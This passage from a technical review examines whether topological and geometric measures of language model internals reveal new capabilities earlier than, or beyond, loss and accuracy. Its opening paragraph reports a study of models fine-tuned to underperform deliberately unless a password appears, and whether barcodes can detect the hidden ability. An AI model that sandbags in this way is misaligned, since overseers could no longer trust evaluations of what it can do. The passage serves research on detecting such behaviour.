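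Fay and colleagues also studied hidden ability more directly by fine-tuning two models to answer poorly unless the prompt contained a password. The barcodes again differed between the two states. However, only one set of prompts contained the password. The result shows that topology can distinguish a model that is using its ability from one that isn't, but not that someone without the password could detect the ability.

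### Changes during fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on example answers that were helpful, harmless or a mixture of both. At each checkpoint, they computed barcodes from the last tokens of a fixed set of prompts. They then measured the change since the previous checkpoint with the Wasserstein distance, which matches the bars of two barcodes and combines the differences between them.

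The loops changed most near the start of training and then settled. In Gemma-3-1B, for example, the change peaked at about step 20 of 300. This early concentration was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints.

Three of the four models had not previously learned to follow instructions. They refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful requests throughout, so their refusal rates did not reveal the internal change. The researchers also compared each checkpoint's next-token probabilities with those of the previous checkpoint, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence, and this finer output measure did show an early change. Across nine runs, the topological measure peaked at the same checkpoint as the output measure in four and one checkpoint earlier in five. A one-checkpoint lead is only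 five steps, the smallest the experiment could have detected.

Simpler geometric measures also showed the early change. The average hidden state, total variance and average distance between points all shifted at about the same time as the loops, then quickly settled while the loops continued to change. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence that topology captures something the simpler measures miss. It might, but the Wasserstein distance includes every bar, so hundreds of short, noisy loops could account for some of the continuing movement.

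They also report that the three types of training data had changed the topology in different ways by the end of training, but this result comes from one full run per type in each model. When they repeated the early part of training three times for three of the models, the types were statistically indistinguishable (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998). The study therefore provides evidence of an early internal change that refusal rates miss, but it didn't test whether any change in the loops accompanied a new ability.

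### A loop that appears with a skill

No known study links a topological feature to a task ability in models with equal loss. Tang and colleagues come closest. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, 149 or 197. These sums wrap around like hours on a clock, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A network can solve this task by arranging the numbers in a ring and moving around it, so there is reason to expect a loop.

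The researchers computed barcodes from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network looks up for its input tokens before the first layer. The networks grokked. In transformers trained on addition modulo 197, the persistence of the longest loop rose from about 0.08 during memorisation to between 0.20 and 0.25 after generalisation. Networks that generalised later also developed the loop later.

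A control experiment by Tang and colleagues strengthens the evidence for this link. They shuffled some of the training answers, which makes the rule harder to learn. When they shuffled up to 10%, the transformers still generalised and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more, the transformers memorised the training answers without generalising, and the correlation between test accuracy and the loops mostly disappeared. The loop therefore isn't just a result of long training or memorisation.

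Training accuracy was near-perfect before and after the loop appeared, so it did not show the change, but test accuracy, measured on new sums, did. In the transformers, test accuracy improved about 1,000 steps before the topology changed, while in a simpler type of network the two changed together. The loop may be part of how the networks add, but detecting it gave no earlier sign of the change than test accuracy did.

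The result also depends on the task having a circular structure. When Tang and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, the longest loop grew only gradually and no single loop stood out. Most language model capabilities have no obvious circular structure, so a researcher would rarely know which loop to look for.

To show that topology provides information that loss doesn't, a study would need to compare models with the same loss on held-out text but different abilities at a task. It would also need to choose the layer, the distance measure and the expected loop before looking at the results, because among hundreds of loops, some are likely to correlate with task performance by chance.

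### Building shapes from test scores

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, propose building the shape from a model's test scores instead of its hidden states. Each point is a task, an edge is the ability to combine two tasks, and a filled triangle is the ability to combine three. A piece belongs to the shape only if the model scores above a chosen threshold on it and on all its parts. Because a model can lose abilities as well as gain them, they use zigzag persistence to follow the shape from one checkpoint to the next.

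Suppose a model can add, multiply and read tables, and can combine any two of these skills but not all three. With skills as points and combinable pairs as edges, its shape is an unfilled triangle, which has one loop. If the model learns to combine all three skills, the triangle fills in and the loop disappears. The loop also disappears if the model instead forgets how to combine addition with multiplication, because the triangle loses an edge. The same change in the number of loops can therefore reflect a gained ability or a lost one. Progress can also leave the number of loops unchanged, since a new skill that combines with only one old skill adds a point and an edge but no loop.

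For reasons like these, the researchers "do not identify every homology class with a semantic capability". A homology class is, roughly, one of the clusters, loops or hollows that the method counts. They call a topological change a candidate for a new capability only if it passes robustness tests, differs from what a random baseline produces, and comes with better performance on a separate task. They also note that the stability theorem does not automatically cover a zigzag across checkpoints.

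The proposal is purely mathematical and includes no measurements of real models. Even if it works, it could show only how measured abilities relate to each other, because the shape would not include any ability that the tests miss.

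## Testing whether internal change comes before behaviour

In small networks trained on artificial tasks, researchers have found internal progress during long periods when accuracy and loss on new examples barely changed. The evidence from language models is weaker, and whether an internal measure seems to change before behaviour depends largely on which two moments researchers compare.

### What a timing test needs

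As well as closely spaced checkpoints and rules fixed beforehand, a timing test needs dates for three events:

1. **The internal change**, such as the step where RankMe reaches its lowest value.
2. **The change in behaviour**, such as the first of three checkpoints in a row with an accuracy of at least 50%.
3. **The change in a continuous output score**, such as the step where the log-probability of the correct answer is halfway between its initial and final values.

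Models change fastest early in training, so it makes sense to measure the lag between two events on a logarithmic scale:

lag = ln(step of the internal change ÷ step of the other change)

A negative lag means that the internal change came first. Suppose RankMe reaches its lowest value at step 800, the log-probability passes its halfway mark at step 500, and accuracy passes 50% at step 4,000. The lag is then −1.61 relative to accuracy and +0.47 relative to the log-probability, so the internal change came before the change in accuracy but after the change in log-probability.

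Even a long lead can be meaningless, because anything that happens early in every training run comes before everything that happens late. Researchers can check for this by looking for the same signal on tasks the model never learns and by comparing the signal with a fixed training step, such as step 1,000.

### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity problem, each input is a random string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is always the product of the same few bits. The network has to learn which ones. With 50 bits and three that matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. Knowing two of the three doesn't help predict the answer, because their product is uncorrelated with it.

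Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this problem. Most stayed at chance for a long time and then improved quickly. In a million trials, no run succeeded almost immediately, whereas some would have if the networks had been searching at random for the right bits. The time a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights, not on which examples it saw.

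The networks were making progress from the start. For example, suppose a single artificial neuron has five inputs, all of its weights start at 1, and the answer is the product of the first two bits. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient has a size of 0.19 for each of the two relevant weights and 0.06 for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore changes the relevant weights three times as fast, even though the neuron can't yet solve the problem. Barak and colleagues proved that a similar gap lets certain larger networks find the right bits.

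To see this progress in trained networks, they tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily while loss and accuracy were flat, and it changed differently in a network trained on random labels. This is strong evidence that internal change comes before behaviour, because even the loss, which is a continuous score, did not show the progress.

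However, parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge doesn't improve predictions at all, whereas it does in most language tasks. For example, a model that can predict only that the next word is a verb will guess the word better than one that can't. Even for parity, the plateau isn't inevitable, since two of the network types had error that fell steadily from the beginning.

### Modular addition

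In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right, but it did badly on new sums until about 10,000 passes through the training data.

They first worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, combines the angles of the two inputs, and gives the highest logit to the answer whose angle matches. It does this at five frequencies, where the frequency is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. At a frequency of 1, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. At a frequency of 35, the next number scores −0.37. Some more distant numbers then score close to 1, but the other frequencies rule them out. Removing the five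 frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues then applied two new measures to the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on them and less on memorised answers.

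| Passes through the data | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network developed its method for adding during the second period, well before it could solve new sums. In the third period, weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with that method.

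The internal change does come first, but the researchers could measure it only because they already knew what the finished network would do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

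Both measures are calculated from the logits, so in this case the outputs contained the evidence of hidden progress. The ordinary loss missed it because it did not separate the useful frequencies from the rest, which required knowing which mechanism to look for. More general internal measures were less useful as early signals. The weights became concentrated in a few frequencies mainly in the third period, when the loss on new sums was already falling. The loop that Tang and colleagues found in similar networks also appeared no earlier than the rise in test accuracy.

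### RankMe in small transformers

Monitoring a real training run requires a measure that works without such knowledge, and Billa tested whether RankMe could be one. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered five models with 405,000 to 85 million parameters. RankMe changed before behaviour did on 75% to 100% of hard tasks, while the local learning coefficient, a measure of the loss surface, did so on none of 24. A later, retitled version adds a 151-million-parameter model and reports that RankMe changed first on every hard task. The figures below are from the later version.

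Each model trained on eight tasks at once, such as copying, sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. Billa saved 206 to 256 checkpoints for most models and counted a task as learned at the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy. The models learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa calculated RankMe for each task from the final layer's hidden states on 200 examples.

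In every task and model, RankMe dropped sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Billa counts the lowest point as the internal event. This point came before the model learned the hard tasks, which were addition, remainders and multiplication. The other five tasks were so easy that many models learned them during the drop, before RankMe reached its lowest point.

Billa computed four other measures on the smallest model, which learned eight of the nine hard combinations of task and level. The sharpest curvature of the loss and the diversity of its gradients changed before behaviour did on all eight, but they varied too much between checkpoints to be useful for monitoring. The effective rank of the gradients changed first on three. Billa counted no event for the local learning coefficient.

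### Would any early event have passed?

RankMe's perfect record is much weaker evidence than it seems. The collapse is over by about step 1,000 in every case, and Billa classified tasks as easy or hard according to when the models learned them. The collapse was therefore bound to come before the models learned the hard tasks.

Using a fixed date is a simple check. The table is based on Billa's figures for when each model learned each hard task. It covers all three levels, whereas the 100% result covers only the middle one.

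| Parameters | RankMe's lowest point before 50% accuracy | Step 1,000 before 50% accuracy | RankMe's lowest point before halfway log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 7.4 million | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 25.2 million | 89% | 89% | 33% |
| 85 million | 89% | 89% | 22% |

Step 1,000, the end of the learning-rate warmup, does exactly as well as RankMe in all five models, even though it contains no information about any task.

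The last column compares RankMe with a continuous output score. In the three larger models, the log-probability of the correct answer usually passed its halfway mark before RankMe reached its lowest point. Billa objects that the model couldn't yet do the task at that mark, since accuracy was typically only 0% to 15%. But the model couldn't do the task when RankMe reached its lowest point either. If both are only early signs, the output score usually comes first in the larger models.

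Part of the rise in log-probability probably has nothing to do with arithmetic. The models choose from 41 characters, so an untrained model gives the right one a log-probability of about −3.71. Learning only that answers consist of digits raises this to −2.30, 38% of the way to zero. A threshold a quarter of the way up is therefore too low to be informative, and RankMe never led at that threshold. Reaching the halfway mark requires learning somewhat more than the format. RankMe's collapse may also partly reflect the model learning which few characters can follow an equals sign.

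RankMe also collapsed in cases where no ability followed. The smallest model never learned the hardest multiplication problems, although its RankMe collapsed on every task. Billa tested two Pythia models on logical deduction, where a model has to work out the order of several objects. RankMe fell to 7.8 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 6.8 in the 410-million-parameter one, both at step 32. The larger model's accuracy reached 50% at the very end of training, while the smaller model's peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

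Billa describes the larger model's result as a lead of about 49,000 steps. RankMe had recovered by step 1,000, and accuracy was 24% at step 50,000. But the length of this gap shows only that the model learned the task late. Billa found the task by screening seven extra benchmarks for one that the model learned late, after the original seven showed no lead.

RankMe might still be useful if its lowest value predicted which tasks a model would learn first. That value put 93% of pairs in the right order when one task was easy and the other hard, but it did no better than chance when both were easy or both were hard.

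Some tasks may also have been labelled easy because of the 50% threshold. In one, the model says whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, so guessing is right half the time. In another, the model compares two numbers, and always answering "less" is right about 49% of the time for two-digit numbers. The largest model was counted as having learned this task by step 100, but it could easily have just guessed luckily.

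Billa's remaining evidence doesn't show whether internal change comes first. Linear probes could read answers from the hidden states before the models produced them reliably, but the two scores aren't comparable because the probe was scored on individual characters and the model on whole answers. A probe that gets 75% of characters right would get a whole three-digit answer right 42% of the time if its errors were independent. That is close to the 43% the smallest model scored on two-digit addition at the checkpoint where the probe scored 75%.

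Billa tested cause and effect directly by freezing layers of the smallest model during the collapse, but the results were inconclusive. Freezing the output layer made the model learn the hardest additions 14,000 steps later, while freezing the input layer made it learn them 8,000 steps earlier. In a repeat with different starting weights, freezing either layer delayed learning.

### The local learning coefficient

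The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how the volume of low-loss weight settings around the model's current weights shrinks as the loss limit tightens. For small ε, the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ. If a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², these settings form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

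Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network. Billa estimates it by taking 500 small, noisy training steps that stay close to the current weights, discarding the first 100, and averaging the rise in loss over the remaining 400.

Billa reports that the coefficient peaked at about step 400 and then declined steadily, and concludes that it gave no advance signal. That conclusion depends on how an advance signal is defined. The smallest model learned its first hard task at step 1,600, so if Billa had counted the peak in the same way as RankMe's lowest point, the coefficient would also have preceded learning on all eight. Billa also describes the coefficient in a figure caption as rising together with accuracy, which is inconsistent with a steady decline.

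Hoogland and colleagues make a different claim for the coefficient in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They tracked it in a small language model and in a transformer trained to do linear regression on examples in its input. Changes in the coefficient divided training into stages and coincided with changes in the networks' structure and behaviour. The two studies are compatible, because a measure that changes at the same time as behaviour can help to date a transition without predicting it. Billa cites a 2026 analysis of grokking by Cullen and colleagues that also found that the coefficient tracks transitions without predicting them.

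### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues (November 2026) call their measure of how sensitive the loss is to a concept's directions Concept Energy. They calculate it for one concept at a time, such as a word's part of speech, in five steps:

1. **Find the concept's directions.** At each layer and checkpoint, they train a linear probe for the concept. The probe's weights define k directions among the d dimensions of the hidden state.
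2. **Find the directions that affect the loss.** For up to eight positions in each of 1,000 passages, they calculate the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if the hidden state moved slightly in each direction.
3. **Measure the overlap.** If U is the set of concept directions, the share of the squared gradient that lies along them is

   share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² ÷ Σ‖g‖²

4. **Compare it with chance.** Random directions would contain k/d of the squared gradient on average, so they calculate

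   engagement = log₂(share ÷ (k/d))

5. **Subtract a control.** They repeat the procedure with a control task that gives each word a random label:

   Concept Energy = engagement for the concept − engagement for the control

For example, the part-of-speech probe has 15 directions, and hidden states in Pythia-410M have 1,024 dimensions, so by chance the directions would contain about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the real directions contain 6% and the control directions 3%, their engagement is about 2 and 1, so the Concept Energy is 1. From step 64 onwards, the actual median Concept Energy for parts of speech was 0.38, so the real directions contained about 30% more of the squared gradient than the control directions.

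Concept Energy is computed from the gradients of the loss, so it can't show that geometry reveals something independent of loss. It breaks the loss down by direction, much as POLCA does with movements of the weights. Training also follows gradients, so it would be unsurprising if the loss became sensitive to a direction before the model got better at using it. Wang and colleagues add that their measure doesn't show whether the model relies on a concept.

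### An earliest peak against a steepest rise

Wang and colleagues' main result is that the first clear peak in Concept Energy usually came before the steepest rise in probe selectivity, which they used to date when a concept became decodable. They averaged each event's date over layers and treated two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart.

When a curve has several peaks, choosing the earliest makes it more likely that the peak comes before the steepest rise. If the peaks and the rise fell at random times, a single peak would come before the rise half the time, the first of two peaks two-thirds of the time, and the first of three peaks three-quarters of the time. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak.

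Comparing one curve's peak with the other's steepest rise has the opposite effect, making a lead harder to find. Even if both curves rose and levelled off together, the peak would come after the steepest rise.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to date Concept Energy, which show how much the choice matters. The numbers are concepts for which it came earlier than decodability, at the same time, or later:

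| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total accumulated | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The highest point is the fairest match for the steepest rise, because both mark the largest event on a curve. It still favours an early change in Concept Energy, but less clearly. Accumulated energy is a stricter test because it gives a late date for any concept whose energy stays positive throughout training.

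For parts of speech, every layer had one clear peak, so there was no advantage from choosing the earliest of several. The peak coincided with the rise in decodability in Pythia-410M and came after it in Pythia-1B. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, about 90% of layers had a single peak, and the two events coincided in Pythia-1B and in 19 of 24 layers of Pythia-410M. By contrast, the type of action a verb describes gave an early signal in most layers of both models under all three definitions.

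Noise probably accounts for some early peaks. Each probe for word-frequency statistics has only one direction, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the engagement of a single random direction in Pythia-410M typically varies by about 0.21. The median Concept Energy was only 0.11 for one of these statistics, which describes how strongly a token depends on the token two places before it. Wang and colleagues averaged several probes and discarded small peaks, but did no formal significance tests.

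The same probe defines both the concept's directions and its decodability, which could create a false link between the two events. To check for this, Wang and colleagues trained separate probes on two halves of the data. The events again coincided, but the test covered only parts of speech in Pythia-410M, where neither event had come first in the original analysis, so it could not confirm that one precedes the other.

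### From probes to behaviour

Information can be decodable from a model's representations without affecting its behaviour, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-410M could make verbs agree with their subjects. Selectivity rose most steeply at about step 297 and Concept Energy first peaked at about step 357, close enough to count as simultaneous. The model's accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences rose most steeply later, at about step 1,414.

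This is a clear fourfold lead over accuracy. But accuracy can hide gradual progress, so the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities would be a better baseline. The probe also used different sentences from the behavioural test, and the last word before the verb alone predicted the right form 84.7% of the time. The probe reached 93% only after roughly step 1,000, much closer to the change in behaviour.

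A second comparison did use a continuous output score. During training, a language model's predictions first move towards simple word statistics, such as how often each token occurs, and then away from them. Wang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between these statistics and the predictions of both models, and used the divergence's lowest point to date the change in behaviour. Concept Energy peaked earlier in all six cases. However, the divergence is lowest when the predictions already match the statistics as closely as they ever will. Wang and colleagues dated the rise in selectivity by its steepest point, and doing the same for the fall in divergence would normally put the change in behaviour earlier and shorten or remove Concept Energy's lead.

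## Testing whether geometry predicts performance beyond loss

A geometric measure adds information about performance only if it improves a forecast that already uses a model's loss and training settings. The broadest study so far, on 108 small models, found that geometry added almost nothing even to a forecast that didn't use loss. Most of the studies with more encouraging results compare texts within one model or checkpoints within one training run, so they don't show whether geometry can be used to distinguish a better model from a worse one.

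### The added-prediction test

The test needs many models with different training settings, and a result to forecast, such as accuracy on a task. It has three steps:

1. **Fit a baseline.** On some of the models, fit a formula such as

   performance = a + b × loss + c × training settings

2. **Add the geometry.** Fit the formula again with one more term, d × geometric measure.
3. **Compare the errors.** Use both formulas to forecast the remaining models.

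The third step is necessary because adding a term to a forecast never worsens its fit to the models used for fitting, even if the term is random noise. Researchers usually report the change in R², the share of the variation in performance that a forecast accounts for. If performance has a variance of 100 and the baseline's average squared error is 20, R² is 0.80. If adding the geometric measure reduces the error to 15, R² rises to 0.85, a gain of 0.05. A useless measure gives a gain near zero, often slightly negative.

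The choice of models to leave out also matters. If researchers leave out models at random, the remaining models will include some that are very similar to those left out. Leaving out every model with a certain batch size is a harder test and better shows how well the forecast would work on a new kind of training run.

To see why the baseline needs training settings, suppose four models have these results:

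| Batch size | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 512 | 70 | 3.6 |
| 512 | 80 | 3.6 |

Models with the same batch size have the same loss whatever their rank, so batch size alone predicts the loss perfectly. Adding rank can't improve the prediction, even though higher rank goes with lower loss overall (the correlation is −0.98). If a model trained with a batch size of 64 had a rank of 75, a line fitted to rank would predict a loss of 3.61, but the loss would be 4.0 if only batch size matters.

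Rank could still help someone who downloads a model without knowing its batch size, because they could infer the batch size from the rank. Batch size may also affect loss by changing the rank, in which case controlling for batch size would hide a real effect of rank. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the rank while keeping the batch size fixed.

### Effective rank in 108 small models

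Kulkarni and colleagues trained OLMo-style models of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings). For each size they varied the batch size, the weight decay, the learning rate, how far the learning rate falls by the end of training, and the amount of training text, from 8 to 128 billion tokens. They count 18 settings per size, but the default appears in all five comparisons, so there may be only 14 different settings.

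The main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding, computed from its singular values and expressed as a percentage of its maximum. Models with a higher rank generally had a lower loss on text like their training data. However, the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5 had ranks from 40% to 80%. The 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5 ranged from 10% to 80%, and the worst models did not have the lowest ranks.

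The training settings explain much of this, because they affected rank and loss in different ways:

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models; moderate decay helps larger ones |
| Different learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot, depending on model size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | Rises | Rises |
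| More text | Rises | Falls |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the updates when batches are small, which pushes many rows of the unembedding in similar directions. Larger batches average over more tokens and keep the rows more varied, but increasing the batch size beyond a certain point doesn't improve the loss.

The last row of the table, which looks like the best evidence for rank, comes from an experiment that changed both the amount of training text and the batch size. To limit the number of training steps, the researchers used a batch size of 32 for 8 billion tokens and 512 for 128 billion. Larger batches raise the rank by themselves, so the extra text may not be responsible for the higher rank.

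A change in architecture shows the same problem. Some models use one matrix as both the input embedding and the unembedding. Sharing the matrix raised the rank of the 4-million-parameter model from 49% to 56% and made its loss slightly worse, from 6.68 to 6.78. In the 75-million-parameter model, sharing also raised the rank, from 85% to 88%, but the loss improved from 4.62 to 4.59.

### New text, compression and late training

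The researchers then tested whether rank predicts how well models do on unfamiliar text. Models' loss on a collection of computer code rose almost linearly with their loss on ordinary text, regardless of their rank, so geometry could add little to the prediction.

The strongest evidence that rank can reveal something loss misses came from quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Some 4-million-parameter models with low weight decay had a good loss but an extremely low rank, and quantisation damaged them severely. The pattern was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million, and the paper's appendix even describes the least damaged models as tending to have lower ranks. Weight decay would also have predicted the damage in the 4-million-parameter models, and researchers can test for such damage directly by quantising a model and measuring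 its loss.

Kulkarni and colleagues also examined saturation, in which a small model's loss gets worse late in training. Earlier studies of small Pythia models had attributed this to low rank. Kulkarni's team trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched Pythia-14M in everything except the arrangement of its attention layers. Pythia-14M's rank dropped sharply as its loss worsened, but neither happened in the new model. When they trained the new model on less text with smaller batches, its rank did become very low, but its loss still didn't worsen.

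Low rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. The researchers also conclude that it isn't necessary, but this experiment can't show that, because the only model that saturated also had a falling rank.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning is a more important test, because a measure that depends on the choice of coordinates could in principle help predict how readily a model learns something new. Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned every model on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web pages. The best results tended to come from high-rank models, but many models of equal or higher rank did much worse. Pretraining loss did not reliably predict the results either.

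Neither loss nor the effective rank of the unembedding revealed a difference between the models that mattered for further training, although people who favour geometry would expect it to help when loss does not reveal such a difference. Showing that loss predicts poorly is therefore not enough to show that geometry predicts better.

After fine-tuning the models, the researchers tested them on ordinary text again to see how much they had forgotten. All models of a given size ended up with similar losses, largely regardless of their original rank or loss. The models trained with low weight decay, which had the lowest ranks, tended to do best.

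### How much geometry added

Kulkarni and colleagues calculated the gain in R² for five geometric measures. Three describe the unembedding: its effective rank, the average cosine similarity between its rows, and its isotropy, or how evenly the rows spread across directions. The other two are the effective rank and average cosine similarity of the final hidden states. The table gives the results for the effective rank of the unembedding and, in the last column, for the best of the five measures.

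| Loss being forecast | Correlation with rank | Same, controlling for training settings | Gain in R² from rank | Largest gain from any measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | −0.70 | −0.13 | −0.003 | 0.029 |
| Computer code | −0.67 | −0.13 | −0.004 | 0.020 |
| Ordinary text, quantised | −0.69 | −0.21 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Computer code, quantised | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Python, after fine-tuning on it | −0.63 | – | −0.003 | 0.071 |
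| Mathematics, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 | −0.002 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary text, after Python | −0.59 | −0.18 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary text, after mathematics | −0.63 | −0.18 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

The correlations in the second column are large, but most of each one disappears after controlling for training settings. The remaining correlations are also somewhat uncertain, since another table in the paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for ordinary text.

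The effective rank of the final hidden states produced the largest gain, 0.071. This was the best of 40 combinations of measure and test, so luck may have contributed, and the same measure produced a gain of only 0.030 on mathematics. This result is still the one most worth following up.

The baseline contained only model size, computation and the number of tokens. Because it left out pretraining loss, even a large gain would not have shown that geometry predicts something beyond loss. It also left out batch size and weight decay, which made it easier to improve on, yet the geometric measures still added little. The researchers plan to release all the checkpoints, so others could repeat the analysis with pretraining loss in the baseline.

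The association may be stronger in larger models. After controlling for training settings, the correlation between rank and loss was close to zero in the two smallest sizes, about −0.25 in the next three and −0.48 in the largest. Only the last was statistically significant, and each size had just 18 models. If none of the six correlations were real, at least one would still reach significance about a quarter of the time.

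Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that their largest batches were too large for the small models and therefore produced high ranks and poor losses. It is therefore unclear whether rank becomes more informative in models with billions of parameters. They also forecast only losses, not task accuracy, and left out intermediate layers. They did not measure flatness, which tracked accuracy among models with nearly equal loss in the earlier experiments on artificial languages.

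### Representation dispersion

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* that geometry can predict performance. They define dispersion as the average cosine distance between pairs of hidden states, usually from the final layer. This distance is 0 if two hidden states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

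Researchers grouped 100,000 passages of 512 tokens by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and measured the dispersion, or spread, of the hidden states within each group. In models from five families, on Wikipedia, news and medical papers, hidden states were more spread out for the passages a model predicted well.

A simple explanation is that confident predictions of different words need hidden states that point in different directions. When a model's predictions are uncertain, it may predict similar common words in every passage, so its hidden states would be more alike. If so, dispersion partly measures confidence, which can already be measured from the output probabilities.

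Their most interesting result compares MMLU exam questions that a model answered correctly with those it got wrong. They drew sets of 100 questions from the two groups, with anything from 0% to 100% answered correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, dispersion rose steadily from 0.080 in the sets with no correct answers to 0.140 in the sets with only correct ones. Perplexity hardly changed, and was slightly higher in the all-correct sets (4.53) than in the all-wrong sets (4.42).

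Here a geometric measure detects something that perplexity, a form of loss, does not. But the perplexity was computed on the question, not the answer, and a model can assign high probability to a question's wording and still answer incorrectly. A fairer comparison would use the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. The questions answered incorrectly may also come from fewer subjects, which would make them more alike.

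Dispersion also describes a set of questions rather than an individual question. The researchers needed the correct answers to build their sets, so someone with unlabelled questions would first need another way to group them.

The researchers also tried to estimate accuracy from dispersion. They learned the relationship from a labelled fifth of MMLU's questions, which number about 14,000, then predicted accuracy on another 70% with an average error of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. That error is small, but the labels alone would probably give a smaller one, because a model's accuracy on a random fifth of the questions would typically be within 1 point of its accuracy on the rest.

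### Comparing texts and comparing models

A relationship that holds across texts within one model need not hold between models. Li, Li and colleagues report dispersion for three Llama models on MMLU and on QuAIL, a reading-comprehension test:

| Model | MMLU, all wrong | MMLU, all right | QuAIL, all wrong | QuAIL, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.092 | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.126 |
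| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.066 | 0.089 |

In every row, hidden states are more dispersed for correct answers. But on QuAIL, the smallest model's hidden states are more dispersed on questions it gets wrong than the largest model's are on questions it gets right. Dispersion can therefore give some indication of which questions a model gets wrong without showing which model is better.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested almost the same measure across models. They used the average cosine similarity of hidden states, which is 1 minus their dispersion. Models with more dispersed hidden states tended to have lower loss on ordinary text, as Li, Li and colleagues would expect, and the correlation between similarity and loss was 0.39. After controlling for training settings, the correlation was −0.03, and adding the measure to the forecast did not improve R². For loss after fine-tuning on Python,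 the correlation was negative even without those controls.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A single model may spread out the texts it predicts confidently, while differences in spread between models come mostly from how developers trained them.

Li, Li and colleagues do also compare models, using a measure they call the dispersion gap. For mathematics, it is the average distance between the unembedding rows of digits plus the average distance from digits to non-mathematical words. They report that the gap put all nine Qwen models they studied in the correct order, with a rank correlation above 0.95. Their full results list eight models, and the figures don't support this claim:

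| Model | Dispersion gap | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.13 | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.59 | 49.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.64 | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.43 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.09 | 55.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.15 | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.15 | 55.6% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.21 | 93.9% |

Among models of the same size, those with a larger gap always have higher accuracy. This pattern does not hold across sizes, since the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model has a larger gap than the best model in the table but barely half its accuracy. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between gap and accuracy is about 0.43 with these straight-line distances and 0.14 with cosine distances. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the gap more cautiously, as a coarse filter for models of the same family and size. Even among such models,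 the gap may mainly reflect which ones had extra training in mathematics, which a developer would already know.

The researchers also followed OLMo-7B through 30 checkpoints. The dispersion gap's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 on mathematics problems and 0.95 on programming problems. They did not control for loss or training time, so the result has the same limitation as the correlations that Li, Agrawal and colleagues found between RankMe and performance on science questions.

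### Changing the spread during training

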